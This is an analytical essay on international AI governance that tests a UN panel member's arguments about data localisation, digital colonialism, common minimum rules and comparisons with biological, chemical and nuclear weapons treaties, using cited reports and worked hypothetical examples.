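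Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, told the UN General Assembly that "the Global South cannot simply become a destination for data centres" while others make the decisions about AI elsewhere. He wanted developing countries to be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets", IANS reported. He also objected that data centres use a host country's water, energy and land while most of the profit goes abroad. In November Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said that the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN must not let a handful of technology giants shape AI to suit their commercial interests, according to The Star's *Anwar warns against tech giants dominating AI development, governance* (2026).

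*The chimera called AI hub*, an opinion piece in the Indian outlet The Wire, makes a similar complaint about new data centres in India. It argues that the chips, servers and cloud systems are imported, and that Indians' data may improve models owned by foreign companies. A localisation rule would do little about this, because foreign companies could store the data in India and still take the profits abroad.

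### Would countries otherwise share on fair terms?

The second premise assumes that if countries did not keep their data at home, they would pool it on terms that suited them all. None of the summaries mentions this assumption. The five small countries in the example could own their program jointly, but they could also hand their 1,000 scans to a foreign company, which would build the program and sell it back to them at whatever price it chose. Their patients would get better diagnoses, but their governments would have no say over the program and no share of the income.

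Karen Hao, a journalist who writes about the AI industry, thinks the second outcome is the usual one. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, an American research group, she said poorer countries upload their data hoping to gain influence, but end up ceding more power to richer ones. She quoted the two people who run Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, as saying that foreign companies are taking Māori data and "trying to sell it back to us as a service".

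Governments have made some attempts to share AI resources more fairly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a working group at the February summit in New Delhi produced a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI resources after countries complained in consultations about scarce computing, poor access to good data and dependence on foreign platforms. Guterres has called for a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries, according to remarks published by the United Nations. The charter is a statement of commitment, and the fund would need contributions before it could help.

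Ravindran has run into this problem with the Trusted AI Commons, a shared resource that countries were much more willing to endorse than to pay for. He told Singh that it had not received enough money to develop anything of its own, so for now it would only collect and publicise other people's tools.

This doesn't refute the premise, because an unfair deal may still be better than no deal. A patient with a rare disease would probably prefer an expensive foreign program to none. But relaxing data rules would not by itself spread power more widely. Someone would also have to settle who owns the resulting models, what they cost and who may inspect them.

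### The case for control

Supporters of sovereign AI worry that a foreign supplier could cut them off. On 12 June 2026, ten days before the newspaper piece appeared, the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two models, and the company shut both down worldwide for almost three weeks, according to TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits*. Indian businesses that relied on the models had no say. Samvada World gives an older example, in which Microsoft blocked the Indian oil company Nayara Energy from its services. Sharing data more freely would not have helped in either case.

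They also make an argument about trade. In Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026), Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, says India exports data and imports intelligence, much as it exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth in colonial times. Raghavan sells Indian models, so he has an interest in saying this, but the idea is much older than his company. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Rafael Grohmann, a media scholar at the University of Toronto, traces digital sovereignty to anti-imperialist economists of the 1970s, who studied how dependence on richer countries shaped a nation's development. If most of the profit comes from turning raw material into finished goods, a country that sells only raw material will stay poor however freely it trades.

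China is probably the best evidence for this side. It has long kept out many foreign internet services and restricts the transfer of data abroad, and it is now one of the two countries Ravindran had in mind. The restrictions evidently did not prevent this, and they may have helped by reserving a huge market for Chinese companies. But China also had money, engineers and more than a billion people. If a country of 2 million copied its rules, the reserved market would be too small to support a leading AI company.

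India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, took a milder position at the General Assembly. He defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and plans for using them (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). He also complained that "non-market practices and market denial" were undermining developing countries' right to industrialise (WebIndia123, *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA*, 2026).

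Jaishankar defended a right to build models at home, but he didn't say that all development should stay there, and he promised that AI would be part of India's partnerships with the Global South. His speech is therefore compatible with Ravindran's premise, although headlines about "sovereign AI" make the two men sound like opponents. It is also compatible with Prime Minister Narendra Modi's request to the G20 in November 2025 for technology that was "global" rather than merely "national", and open-source rather than exclusive (Embassy of India, Kathmandu, *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G20 Summit*, 2025). India could meet both aims by building its own models and publishing them.

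One objection to data sovereignty is that a government that controls its country's data may use it against its own citizens. Arora and Manohar (2025), writing in an Indian law review, accept that India's policies aim to limit the power of large technology companies, but argue that states in the Global South also use digital tools to reinforce their own control. People may gain little when power over their data passes from a US company to the Indian government.

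### Ravindran's advice to India

Ravindran advises India to try to join the two leading countries, which would presumably mean building its own frontier models (the most capable general models). This at first seems to contradict his premise. He told Singh that in the meantime India should work out how to use existing models safely rather than wait for homegrown ones.

The premise and the advice can both be right. Ravindran objects to a world where every country has to keep its AI at home, because most countries couldn't, and India may be one of the few that could. But if India succeeded, three countries would control the best models instead of two, and Kenya or Laos would be little better off unless India shared what it built.

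He also suggested that India use access to its market as leverage, as it had in other sectors. Others agree. Yadav (2026), in *The fable lesson*, calls India the largest market for AI users and developers after the United States and China, and thinks no global AI company can ignore it. *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, from the think tank ORF America, predicts that New Delhi will make market access harder if Indians can't use the best American models.

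The threat may be weaker than it sounds. India is Anthropic's second-largest market by consumption, according to industry estimates reported in Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026), but Aishwarya Lakshmi T puts its share of the company's customers at only 5.8% in 2025. The US government ordered the cut-off in June, against Anthropic's commercial interests, and a government worried about national security may not mind much if a company loses 5.8% of its customers.

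This supports Ravindran's view that access is a matter for governments, and India has treated it as one. Patel (2026) reports in *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* that India used talks in Washington in June to raise the risk that sudden export restrictions could interrupt its access to American AI. But a private understanding between India and the United States would not help other countries. Most lack a market as large as India's to bargain with, though a few have something else to offer. Jahangir and Hendrix note that the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa both linked AI to their minerals at the General Assembly.

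This kind of leverage is also in tension with his first premise. To bargain with access to its market, India has to be willing to restrict foreign AI products. If many countries did the same, companies would face more of the mismatched rules he wants to avoid.

### A small country that localises its health data

Suppose one of the five small countries passes a law barring health records from leaving its territory. Its government has good reasons, since patients may trust hospitals more and no foreign company can take the records and sell back a program trained on them.

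The country has to store and process the records at home, at a high cost per person. It also drops out of the shared project, which then has 800 patients instead of the 1,000 it needs, so the other four countries lose their program too, although they changed nothing. This is the strongest argument for an international agreement, because a law that looks sensible to one government harms its neighbours.

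The country can still import a program trained elsewhere on other patients, but it may not work well. Shaastra, the IIT Madras magazine, describes a similar failure in translation software. Chameli, a community worker from India's Ho tribe, could not find a translation model that recognised "gein", the Ho word for a kind of mushroom. A model trained without a community's data is likely to serve that community badly. Localisation makes this more likely unless someone inside the country trains the model.

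The country could avoid most of these drawbacks with a narrower law. It could let records leave for approved research if it co-owns the results, or keep the records within its borders and join the project through federated learning. Either way, it would keep its data sovereignty, because its law would still govern its data. Ravindran's premise holds for this country only if it chooses the strictest version of the rule.

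### A large country that builds its own model

India is already trying this. The government has spent more than a billion rupees (roughly $11 million) to help over a dozen companies get access to AI chips, according to *India launches indigenous AI with Sarvam, Gnani.ai, BharatGen* (2026) in Organiser, a weekly close to the governing party. In February 2026 Sarvam, Gnani.ai and the state-backed BharatGen presented language and voice models that they intend to train, run and govern entirely within India. After the American order in June, the government asked Niti Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in the country's AI strategy, according to Free Press Journal's *Govt to double down on indigenous AI infra development*. Another series of models, Chariot-1, followed late in the year, according to Lan's *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?* (2026).

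None of this has put India level with the two leaders. ThePrint lists the obstacles as years of underinvestment in computing, a late start, heavy reliance on foreign cloud companies and cautious investors. Yadav adds that India has no chip industry able to supply a frontier model and would need many years to build one. These problems have little to do with data. India is still behind even though it has more people to collect data from than any other country.

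Sarvam's business shows the limits of self-sufficiency in practice. The government gives the company preferential access to chips, and in November 2026 it said it would offer a service for running open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan point out in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that several of these models are Chinese. Critics asked whether a state-supported company should be building a business on foreign models.

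Running downloaded models on computers in India may still be a sensible way to become less dependent. No government can withdraw a model that an Indian company already runs this way, although the developer can stop publishing new versions. India would have a fallback if the United States cut it off again, without having to match the American models first. The Financial Express quotes an expert who says Chinese models such as Qwen can also be much cheaper to run locally, but warns that Washington might read their widespread use as a geopolitical signal.

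A large country's own model could therefore make AI less concentrated, the opposite of what the second premise implies. This depends largely on whether the country publishes the model. If India released a good medical model for anyone to download, a country of 2 million people could run it on its own patients' records without sending them abroad.

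## Would common minimum rules protect countries that do not build AI?

Ravindran's third premise, as Ease My Prep reports it, is the centre of his case. It combines three claims: many Asian and African governments cannot write or enforce strong AI rules, their people suffer or miss out as their countries become digital colonies, and minimum rules agreed by all countries would make up for these governments' weakness.

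There is good evidence that most governments lack the capacity to regulate AI. People in poorer countries get worse AI systems, but weak regulation is seldom the main reason. Minimum rules could help a government spot and reject a bad product if someone enforced them. They would do much less to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers.

### What makes a country a digital colony?

The idea is older than modern AI. In 1969 the media scholar Herbert Schiller argued that poor countries were coming under the power of rich ones by importing their communications equipment and software. Fifty years later, Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argued that the data economy colonises human life by turning it into raw material.

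Europeans have also spoken of their own colonisation. In *L'Union européenne, colonie du monde numérique ?* (2013), the French senator Morin-Desailly asked whether the European Union was a colony of the digital world. Six months later, in a speech to a cyber-defence symposium, *La colonisation numérique de l'Europe* (2013), she said the colonisation was under way.

People who describe AI in terms of colonialism disagree about who the coloniser is and what to do about it. After the Paris AI summit, Goswami, in *The colonial era of AI is here*, blamed technology companies that "have effectively colonised the digital frontier". Ravindran expects governments, more than companies, to decide who gets the best models. Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam warned at the New Delhi summit that India would become a "digital colony" if it did not build its own basic AI technology, according to Asianet Newsable's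 *India must build own AI to avoid becoming a digital colony*. Countries too small to build a leading model cannot use that remedy, and Ravindran's minimum rules are meant for them.

Importing AI cannot by itself make a country a digital colony, or every country would be one. American AI companies depend on TSMC in Taiwan to make their most advanced chips, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. As Maya Sherman said in an interview with Shaastra, no country is fully sovereign in AI.

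A digital colony differs from an ordinary importer in whether it can inspect, refuse and replace what it imports. A country that imports all its buses can usually do all three. Its mechanics can open the engine, its transport ministry can take unsafe buses off the road, and it can buy new ones from another manufacturer. But a hospital that uses a foreign AI system over the internet may be unable to find out how the developer trained it or when the developer last changed it. Switching is also slow and expensive once the staff have arranged their work around the system.

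The answers depend on the kind of model as well as on the country. The UN Panel rates outsiders' control over a proprietary model as "none" and over an open-weight model, which anyone can download, as "medium". The rating is higher if the developer also publishes the training data. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

Having more suppliers also helps countries that do not build AI. According to Gateway House, an Indian foreign policy think tank, India is offering low-cost AI models and digital public infrastructure (shared building blocks for digital services) to more than 45 countries as an alternative to "digital colonisation". A country that switches from an American system to an Indian one still imports its AI, but it can threaten to leave either supplier if both are willing to serve it.

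### The Panel's Preliminary Report

The fullest evidence on the premise is in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published on 1 July 2026. Ravindran is one of its 40 authors, so any agreement with him is not independent confirmation.

The authors come from 37 countries, eight of them African. They had about three months after their first meeting in March, during which they met in person for three days and online more than 60 times. Their job was to review existing research, and the UN resolution that created the Panel limited them to non-military uses of AI. Staff from the United Nations University helped with the drafting but answered to the Panel on content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money or other help. The text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point, so readers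 can't tell from it which sentences Ravindran would defend.

The Panel's position on dependence is close to Ravindran's. It found that computing, data and the expertise to evaluate AI are concentrated where companies build it. Most UN member states therefore rely on "systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context", which is nearly a definition of a digital colony. The Panel also thought that quick international action on shared standards could prevent a "race to the bottom" between companies and between countries. It came no closer to endorsing minimum rules, because its mandate does not let it prescribe policy.

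The figure of more than 40 governance frameworks comes from Dickinson's *AI explained*, an article for the UN's news service. The Panel itself counted over 40 *types* of governance instrument and found them concentrated at the corporate level. Many are therefore companies' own policies, so the number is weak evidence of how far national laws differ. The Panel did write that some countries have passed AI laws with "fundamentally contradictory rules", but it gave no example.

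The Panel's finding that hardly anyone tests these instruments matters more for Ravindran. Some have no way of measuring anything, and others measure only inputs, such as money or training courses. The Panel called the evidence of real-world effectiveness "thin", so it has no conclusion on whether minimum rules protect anyone.

Governments must choose between acting now on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence, by which time it may be too late to act. The Panel calls this the "evidence dilemma". For example, a health ministry might wait two years for a proper trial of a diagnostic system. By then, hospitals could depend on the system, and the developer could have replaced the version in the trial. The Panel's account of the dilemma draws on Bengio (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bengio also co-chairs the Panel, so the two reports should not count as separate authorities.

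"My message to governments is simple: do not wait," UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch, according to UN News. But the dilemma is also a reason to worry about acting early, because mistakes in a global rule are hard to correct. Rules that make companies test their products and report accidents are the safest to adopt early, since they produce the evidence governments lack.

The Panel will publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026). Mila, the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded, expects the next annual report to inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May. The Panel also plans shorter briefs, and its listed subjects include whether governance instruments work. A brief on that subject could be more useful for judging this premise than anything the Panel has published so far.

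### Which governments can regulate AI?

The United Nations report cites two figures on regulatory capacity from the UN's trade and development agency. In 2025 the agency found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South and about 60% of the UN's members, took no part in the major discussions on AI governance. It also found that fewer than a third of developing countries had a national AI strategy.

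Only 29 countries nominated an adviser to the International AI Safety Report, and only 22 endorsed the guidance note from Ravindran's working group. The Global Dialogue has since given every member state a place to speak, so the figure of 118 is partly out of date. But a government with no AI specialists can attend a meeting and still have little influence on it.

None of these figures measures whether a government could examine an AI product and order a company to fix it. A government may have a polished AI strategy but nobody to carry it out. Competent regulators, such as those for medicines, may also exist in countries that have no AI strategy. The Panel accepts that capacity is "currently undermeasured". Counting the governments that employ people able to test an AI system would be a better guide.

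Ravindran is right about Asia and Africa, but he could have gone further, because rich countries have the same problem. The Panel found that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, and that many could not assess a frontier model. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, also warns that AI is advancing faster than "regulators can staff up".

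This limits what minimum rules can require of governments. If every government had to assess frontier models itself, many rich countries would fail too. Narrower products are easier to assess. The Panel points out that AI for a specific diagnostic task fits within existing medical regulation, and many countries without an AI regulator have somebody who approves medical equipment.

### How much of the harm comes from weak rules?

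Some of the clearest evidence of harm concerns language, including translation errors that could kill someone in a clinic. Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. Research described in the United Nations report found that translation software had rendered smallpox as syphilis, gonorrhoea as diabetes, and the intravenous antibiotics patients had received as "intravenous insecticides".

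AI models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English. Safeguards designed around American or European habits may miss local kinds of crime. The Panel gives the example of an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language.

These findings show that people in poorer countries are exposed to bad AI, but they don't show that weak regulation is the cause. A Tigrinya speaker in Stockholm who used the same software would get the same translation, even though EU rules apply there. The software is bad because developers have little Tigrinya text to train on and probably few paying customers who speak the language. A law can't create the text, but it could require somebody to test the software before a clinic relies on it.

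Regulation is even less relevant to people who have no access to AI. The Panel estimates that more than 1,000 languages have the speakers, technology and data to support AI but remain unserved, and that a quarter of the world's population is offline. Minimum safety rules would not bring anyone online, and rules that were expensive to meet could give companies another reason to skip small markets.

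### A health ministry buys a diagnostic system

Here is a hard case for minimum rules, with invented numbers. The health ministry of a country with no AI regulator buys a foreign system that listens to patients describe their symptoms over the phone and decides who needs to see a doctor urgently. The company advertises 93% accuracy, which it measured in English.

The system handles 100,000 patients a year. It is right 93% of the time for the 30,000 who speak English, as promised, but only 75% of the time for the 70,000 who speak local languages. The ministry expects 7,000 wrong decisions a year. There are actually 19,600, including 17,500 for patients who don't speak English, but nobody notices because nobody is counting them.

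Now suppose all countries have agreed on one minimum rule: anyone who sells medical AI must test it in every language they offer it in and show the buyer the results.

If the buyer enforces the rule, the ministry refuses to pay until it has seen the test results. This takes only an official who knows the rule and can hold up the contract, not an AI regulator. The official would also have more bargaining power, because a company that may ignore one small country asking for tests in its own languages can't ignore all its customers. Countries that share a language can use the same results.

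The company might test its product carelessly or choose easy cases. The ministry could check by having local doctors review the system's decisions on 100 patients who speak a given language. A system with 93% accuracy would make about seven mistakes and this one about 25, so the problem would be obvious. Checking ten languages would take 1,000 patients, which is a lot of work for a small ministry but much less than running a regulator. Neighbouring countries could share the work, perhaps with testing tools from the planned Trusted AI Commons.

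Smaller differences are harder to catch. The Panel describes a health assistant, built into one country's national health app, that was right 93% of the time, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. On 100 patients, that is seven mistakes versus 15, and chance could make the gap look smaller. The ministry would also have to repeat the check whenever the company changed the model, which could be often.

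**If the developer's home state enforces the rule**, the company cannot export the system until inspectors there have approved the tests. The buyer's government has the least to do under this option, which helps the weakest governments most. But the inspectors may accept whatever the company sends them, because they probably don't speak the languages of the buyer's country and they answer to voters who will never use the product abroad.

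The company could also easily comply by dropping the local languages. Whether that helps the 70,000 patients depends on the care they had before. If nurses working alone make the right decision 70% of the time, they will make 21,000 mistakes a year, 3,500 more than the system made. If they are right 80% of the time, they will make 14,000 mistakes, and the patients are better off without the system.

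A bad system can therefore be better than the alternative, and a foreign inspector can't easily tell when it is. This is a reason for the minimum rule to require test results but not set a global pass mark. A pass mark of 90% would take the system away from patients in both versions of the example. With the test results, the ministry could compare the system with its own nurses and decide whether to use it.

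**If no one enforces the rule**, an honest company still runs the tests, but a less honest one can skip them and supply a certificate, which the ministry files. The country could end up worse off than with no rule, because without the certificate an official might have asked for a trial. The rule would give the 70,000 patients very little protection, though a doctor or journalist who noticed the mistakes could point to a promise that the company had broken.

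The case supports a weaker version of Ravindran's claim. Common rules can save a government from having to write its own, which is hard without specialists. Somebody still has to check that companies obey the rules, and the buyer has the best reason to check properly. Countries that do not build AI would therefore need some capacity to check compliance themselves, though far less than they would need to regulate AI alone.

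### Do money and skills matter more?

One objection is that poor countries mainly lack computing, trained people and money, which better rules would not supply. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, came close to this view in the United Nations press release when the Panel's report appeared: "The benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist."

The Panel's health examples support Gill. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and has saved thousands of them from losing their sight. This was possible because a network of clinics already existed to treat the people it identified. Without clinics, even a perfectly tested program would have been of little use to patients. In Rwanda, health workers responded well to an AI assistant that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, but someone first had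 to pay for reliable translation.

The reply is that a government needs some rules to spend the money well. The ministry in the example had the money for a diagnostic system, but the one it bought made nearly three times as many mistakes as the ministry expected. With a larger budget and no tests, it might have bought more of the same system. Testing also costs little compared with clinics or data centres, so a government can usually pay for both.

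Diplomats have limited time. If a poor country could win only one concession in an international negotiation, the Panel's evidence would favour help with clinics, data and training over minimum rules. Some kinds of help would also support the rules. The Panel suggests regional AI safety institutes and lending technical experts to regulators, either of which would give the ministry someone to run its checks.

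### Who would write the minimum?

The countries that build AI might write the minimum rules to suit themselves. They have most of the experts, and their companies have most of the information. The United Nations report says that AI companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own safety, and that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Negotiators who needed a text quickly would probably borrow those methods. A minimum rule that required testing only in English would not have helped the patients in the example.

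The rules could also be too strict. Jahangir and Hendrix reported that at the UN General Assembly in September, Pakistan supported calls to slow the development of frontier models but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If only today's leaders in AI could afford to meet the safety requirements, the rules would protect their position. A similar fear, of a "non-proliferation" regime, appears in SuperKalam's notes.

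Ravindran's design partly protects countries from rules that are too weak, because each country may add stricter rules to the common minimum. A country would lose that freedom only if the agreement also required it to admit any product that met the minimum, as trade agreements sometimes do. Negotiators for countries that do not build AI should probably pay more attention to whether the agreement includes that requirement than to the level of the minimum. The design does not protect countries from rules that are too strict, because none may go below the minimum.

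Countries that do not build AI also have more power as buyers than as negotiators. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the Panel, told UN News that no country can deal with AI on its own, and wondered whether the UN's member states would act. The United States voted against appointing the Panel's members, so it may well refuse to sign common rules. But buyers can enforce a rule without the agreement of the seller's government. If 100 health ministries demanded the same language tests, a company in California would have to run them to keep those sales.

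### Would safer imports deepen dependence?

A more basic criticism is that the UN's approach could entrench the concentration of AI that the Panel warns about. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN has two incompatible goals: to spread AI quickly through poorer countries and to reduce the power a few companies have over it. Spreading AI quickly brings more customers and private investment to the companies that already dominate.

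McNeil, who studies the politics of AI governance at McMaster University in Canada, gives the example of a country that builds its own data centres. Domestic companies may own the buildings and still use NVIDIA's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. The country has more AI, but its government may have no more control over it. He has the same doubt about the Global Fund on AI that Guterres proposed. If technology companies contribute computing, models and training, the fund could tie poor countries more closely to those companies.

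McNeil is a little hard on the Panel when he faults it for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control over computing, data and talent, because its mandate is to avoid prescribing policy. The Panel wrote only that the fund "may help", and it also discussed open-weight models, which a foreign supplier cannot withdraw. McNeil would answer that choosing which options to discuss is itself political. He has a point, since a list that includes private investment but not breaking up monopolies already favours some policies over others.

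His argument is harder to answer when applied to minimum rules. In the example, language tests would help the ministry inspect the foreign system and refuse it, but not replace it. If the company improved the system to pass the tests, patients would be safer, but the ministry would also have good reason to put it in every clinic. After a few years, the health service might be unable to work without it.

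Many governments would accept that bargain, and for a country of 2 million people it may be the best one available. A minimum rule could also improve the terms by requiring suppliers to hand over a customer's records in a format competitors can read, and to give a year's notice before withdrawing a medical system. The ministry would still import its AI, but it would have time to find another supplier.

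## The comparison with weapons treaties

Ravindran's last premise, as Ease My Prep reports it, is that AI may need treaties like those on biological and chemical weapons. The comparison is partly right, but those treaties already ban such weapons however people design them, so a new agreement would have to control AI itself. That is harder because a model that could help a poisoner also helps chemists, doctors and schoolchildren. A stricter agreement might also more closely resemble the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has refused to join for more than half a century.

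### Who feared a "non-proliferation" regime?

SuperKalam doesn't name the person who worried that global rules could reserve AI for a few powerful countries, and neither do the other summaries. La Excellence IAS Academy, a coaching company in Hyderabad, advises that global rules should not let advanced countries restrict poorer countries' AI, without naming a speaker. Ease My Prep doesn't mention the worry.

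The worry may well have been a question put to Ravindran. The best evidence is the opening of the piece, which Khan Global Studies' *News Highlights* appears to reproduce. It has no byline and introduces the UN bodies in a reporter's neutral voice, which reads more like the start of an interview than of an essay by a member of the Panel. The *Indian Express* was also already familiar with the comparison, having published an article in February that drew lessons for AI from India's nuclear history. Vision IAS's *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955* (2026) summarises that article.

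Ravindran told Singh that AI was not the first technology that had broad effects on security and was controlled by a few countries. He recalled "mutual deterrence, controlled access, and other mechanisms" from the past, but didn't say whether he thought controlled access had been fair.

The fear is old in India, whoever raised it in June. Deccan Herald's *Ayes to AI but with eyes open*, written after an AI summit in New Delhi in 2023, describes the wish to avoid "AI Colonialism" as a lesson from the nuclear treaty. The Indian analyst Sundeep Waslekar cites the same treaty in The Jordan Times' *Global politics of AI* when discussing who gets to write the world's rules. The fear needs an answer even if Ravindran does not share it.

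### The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975. Its drafters couldn't list every germ that someone might turn into a weapon, so they banned weapons by purpose. A member may keep dangerous microbes for peaceful work, such as making vaccines, but only in the types and quantities that the work justifies. This wording also covers germs that nobody had thought of in 1975, including any that people design with AI.

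The convention has no inspectors. António Guterres told its members in December 2026 that it provided no way to verify compliance and had no permanent body to follow developments in science, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The think tank ORF noted in 2024 that the convention's support unit had three employees, compared with about 500 at the equivalent body for chemical weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

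The Soviet Union took advantage of this. It helped to write the convention, joined it and then ran a huge secret germ weapons programme for years. Guterres still credits the convention with helping to prevent a biological catastrophe for more than 50 years. It is hard to say how much credit it deserves, because germ weapons are also difficult to produce and aim. ORF warns that newer techniques may remove some of those difficulties.

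AI is ahead of biology in one respect, because the Panel already provides roughly the regular scientific assessment that Guterres says the convention lacks. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes how the UN's disarmament research institute has been trying to fill that gap for biology with meetings on scientific advice and practical tools.

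### The Chemical Weapons Convention: a ban with inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans chemicals according to their purpose. Chlorine killed soldiers in the First World War, but it also disinfects drinking water, so banning it entirely would do more harm than good. The convention prohibits its use as a weapon and allows its use in water treatment.

The convention also sets up a way to check that members comply. It sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A company that handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical has to report it to its government, which declares it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors visit plants to compare the declarations with what is there. A member can also demand an inspection of another member at short notice,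 though none ever has.

By 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The best-known failure is Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stock, but later used chemical weapons against its own people again, OPCW investigators found. Inspectors are much better at checking declared weapons than at finding hidden ones.

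### The nuclear treaty: unequal duties

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but promise not to pass them on and to negotiate towards disarmament. The others promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to nuclear technology for peaceful uses.

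India has never joined because it considers this division discriminatory. It tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998, too late to be placed in the first class. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and North Korea joined and left.

Even so, the treaty probably worked better than most people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Hallberg, Al-Shahristani and Neuneck (2026) wrote *Recommitting to the NPT* for Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that works for disarmament. They credit the treaty with significantly constraining the spread of nuclear weapons, but also warn that it faces an "acute, potentially existential, crisis".

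India objects to unequal weapons treaties, but it belongs to both of the other conventions and destroyed its own chemical weapons under inspection. In October 2026 it backed their "full, effective, and non-discriminatory implementation", according to The New Indian Express' *India urges global vigilance over transfer of sensitive weapons technology* (2026). In a statement to the OPCW's executive council, India also asked members to consider both the benefits and the possible misuse of new technologies. India might therefore accept an AI agreement with intrusive inspections if American and Chinese companies had to admit the inspectors too.

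### AI on the same scale

| | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the treaty bans | Weapons, for every member | Weapons, for every member | Weapons, for all members but five | No treaty yet |
| Can inspectors see and count it? | Hardly, since germs multiply | Mostly, by plant and tonne | Yes, by the kilogram | Large groups of chips yes, copies of a model no |
| Can they separate civil from military use? | Only by purpose | By purpose, with lists and quantities | Partly, by how far a country enriches uranium | Hardly at all |
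| Who holds it? | Laboratories almost everywhere | Chemical industries in many countries | A few dozen countries | Two countries lead in building it, and anyone can use it |
| What do non-members lose? | Very little | Trade in some listed chemicals | Most civil nuclear trade | Perhaps chips and the best models |

The first row is the hardest to fill in for AI. Bhide, co-founder of an Indian advisory firm, and Rakshit, a consultant, argue that the NPT defined precisely which technologies and actions it covered, whereas AI is too broad and changes too quickly for that (*As AI technology advances rapidly, can global governance frameworks keep up?*, 2025). They are right about any treaty on AI as a whole, but a treaty could prohibit the use of AI to make weapons without defining AI very exactly. The biological convention solved the same problem with germs by banning a purpose.

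In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a ban on AI bioweapons to the UN Security Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). Such a ban would be easy to write but would add little on its own, because members of the Biological Weapons Convention have already promised not to make bioweapons of any kind. It would be most useful if it created duties for people the convention barely touches, such as requiring developers to test whether a model gives dangerous help before they release it.

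Ravindran is concerned about people misusing AI, but treaties are agreements between governments. Both conventions deal with this by requiring each member to outlaw the weapons in its own territory. An AI treaty would have to do the same, so it would depend on national police and regulators, including those of governments that Ravindran thinks are too weak to write their own AI rules.

### How likely is misuse?

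Published assessments treat AI help with weapons as a serious possibility but are much less certain how large the danger is. Bengio's International AI Safety Report found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a beginner develop biological weapons. This falls short of showing that the models would help. A beginner with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

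Sarawagi and Namdeo (2026), in *Navigating AI Bio-risk Frontier*, divide the problem into four parts: AI that designs biological molecules, chatbots whose knowledge people can use for good or ill, misinformation, and cyberattacks on biological facilities. The weapons treaties are relevant to the first two, but they offer no model for dealing with false rumours about an epidemic or with someone who breaks into a laboratory's computers.

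In September 2026 several of Ravindran's colleagues on the Panel criticised "apocalyptic" talk about AI, according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). One was Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind, who said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Barral works for a company that a strict treaty would bind. Ravindran does not, but his priorities are similar. When Singh asked him which risk deserved more attention, he chose people's emotional dependence on AI. He accepted that chemical and biological risks might have a broader immediate impact, but did not want research on social effects to wait.

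The weapons premise therefore supports taking a precaution against something that may never happen. That can still be reasonable, since even a small chance of an engineered epidemic would justify some expense. Governments banned biological weapons without waiting for a biological war.

### Could anyone verify an AI agreement?

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. In this respect AI resembles nuclear material, which inspectors can find because producing it requires plants that are hard to hide.

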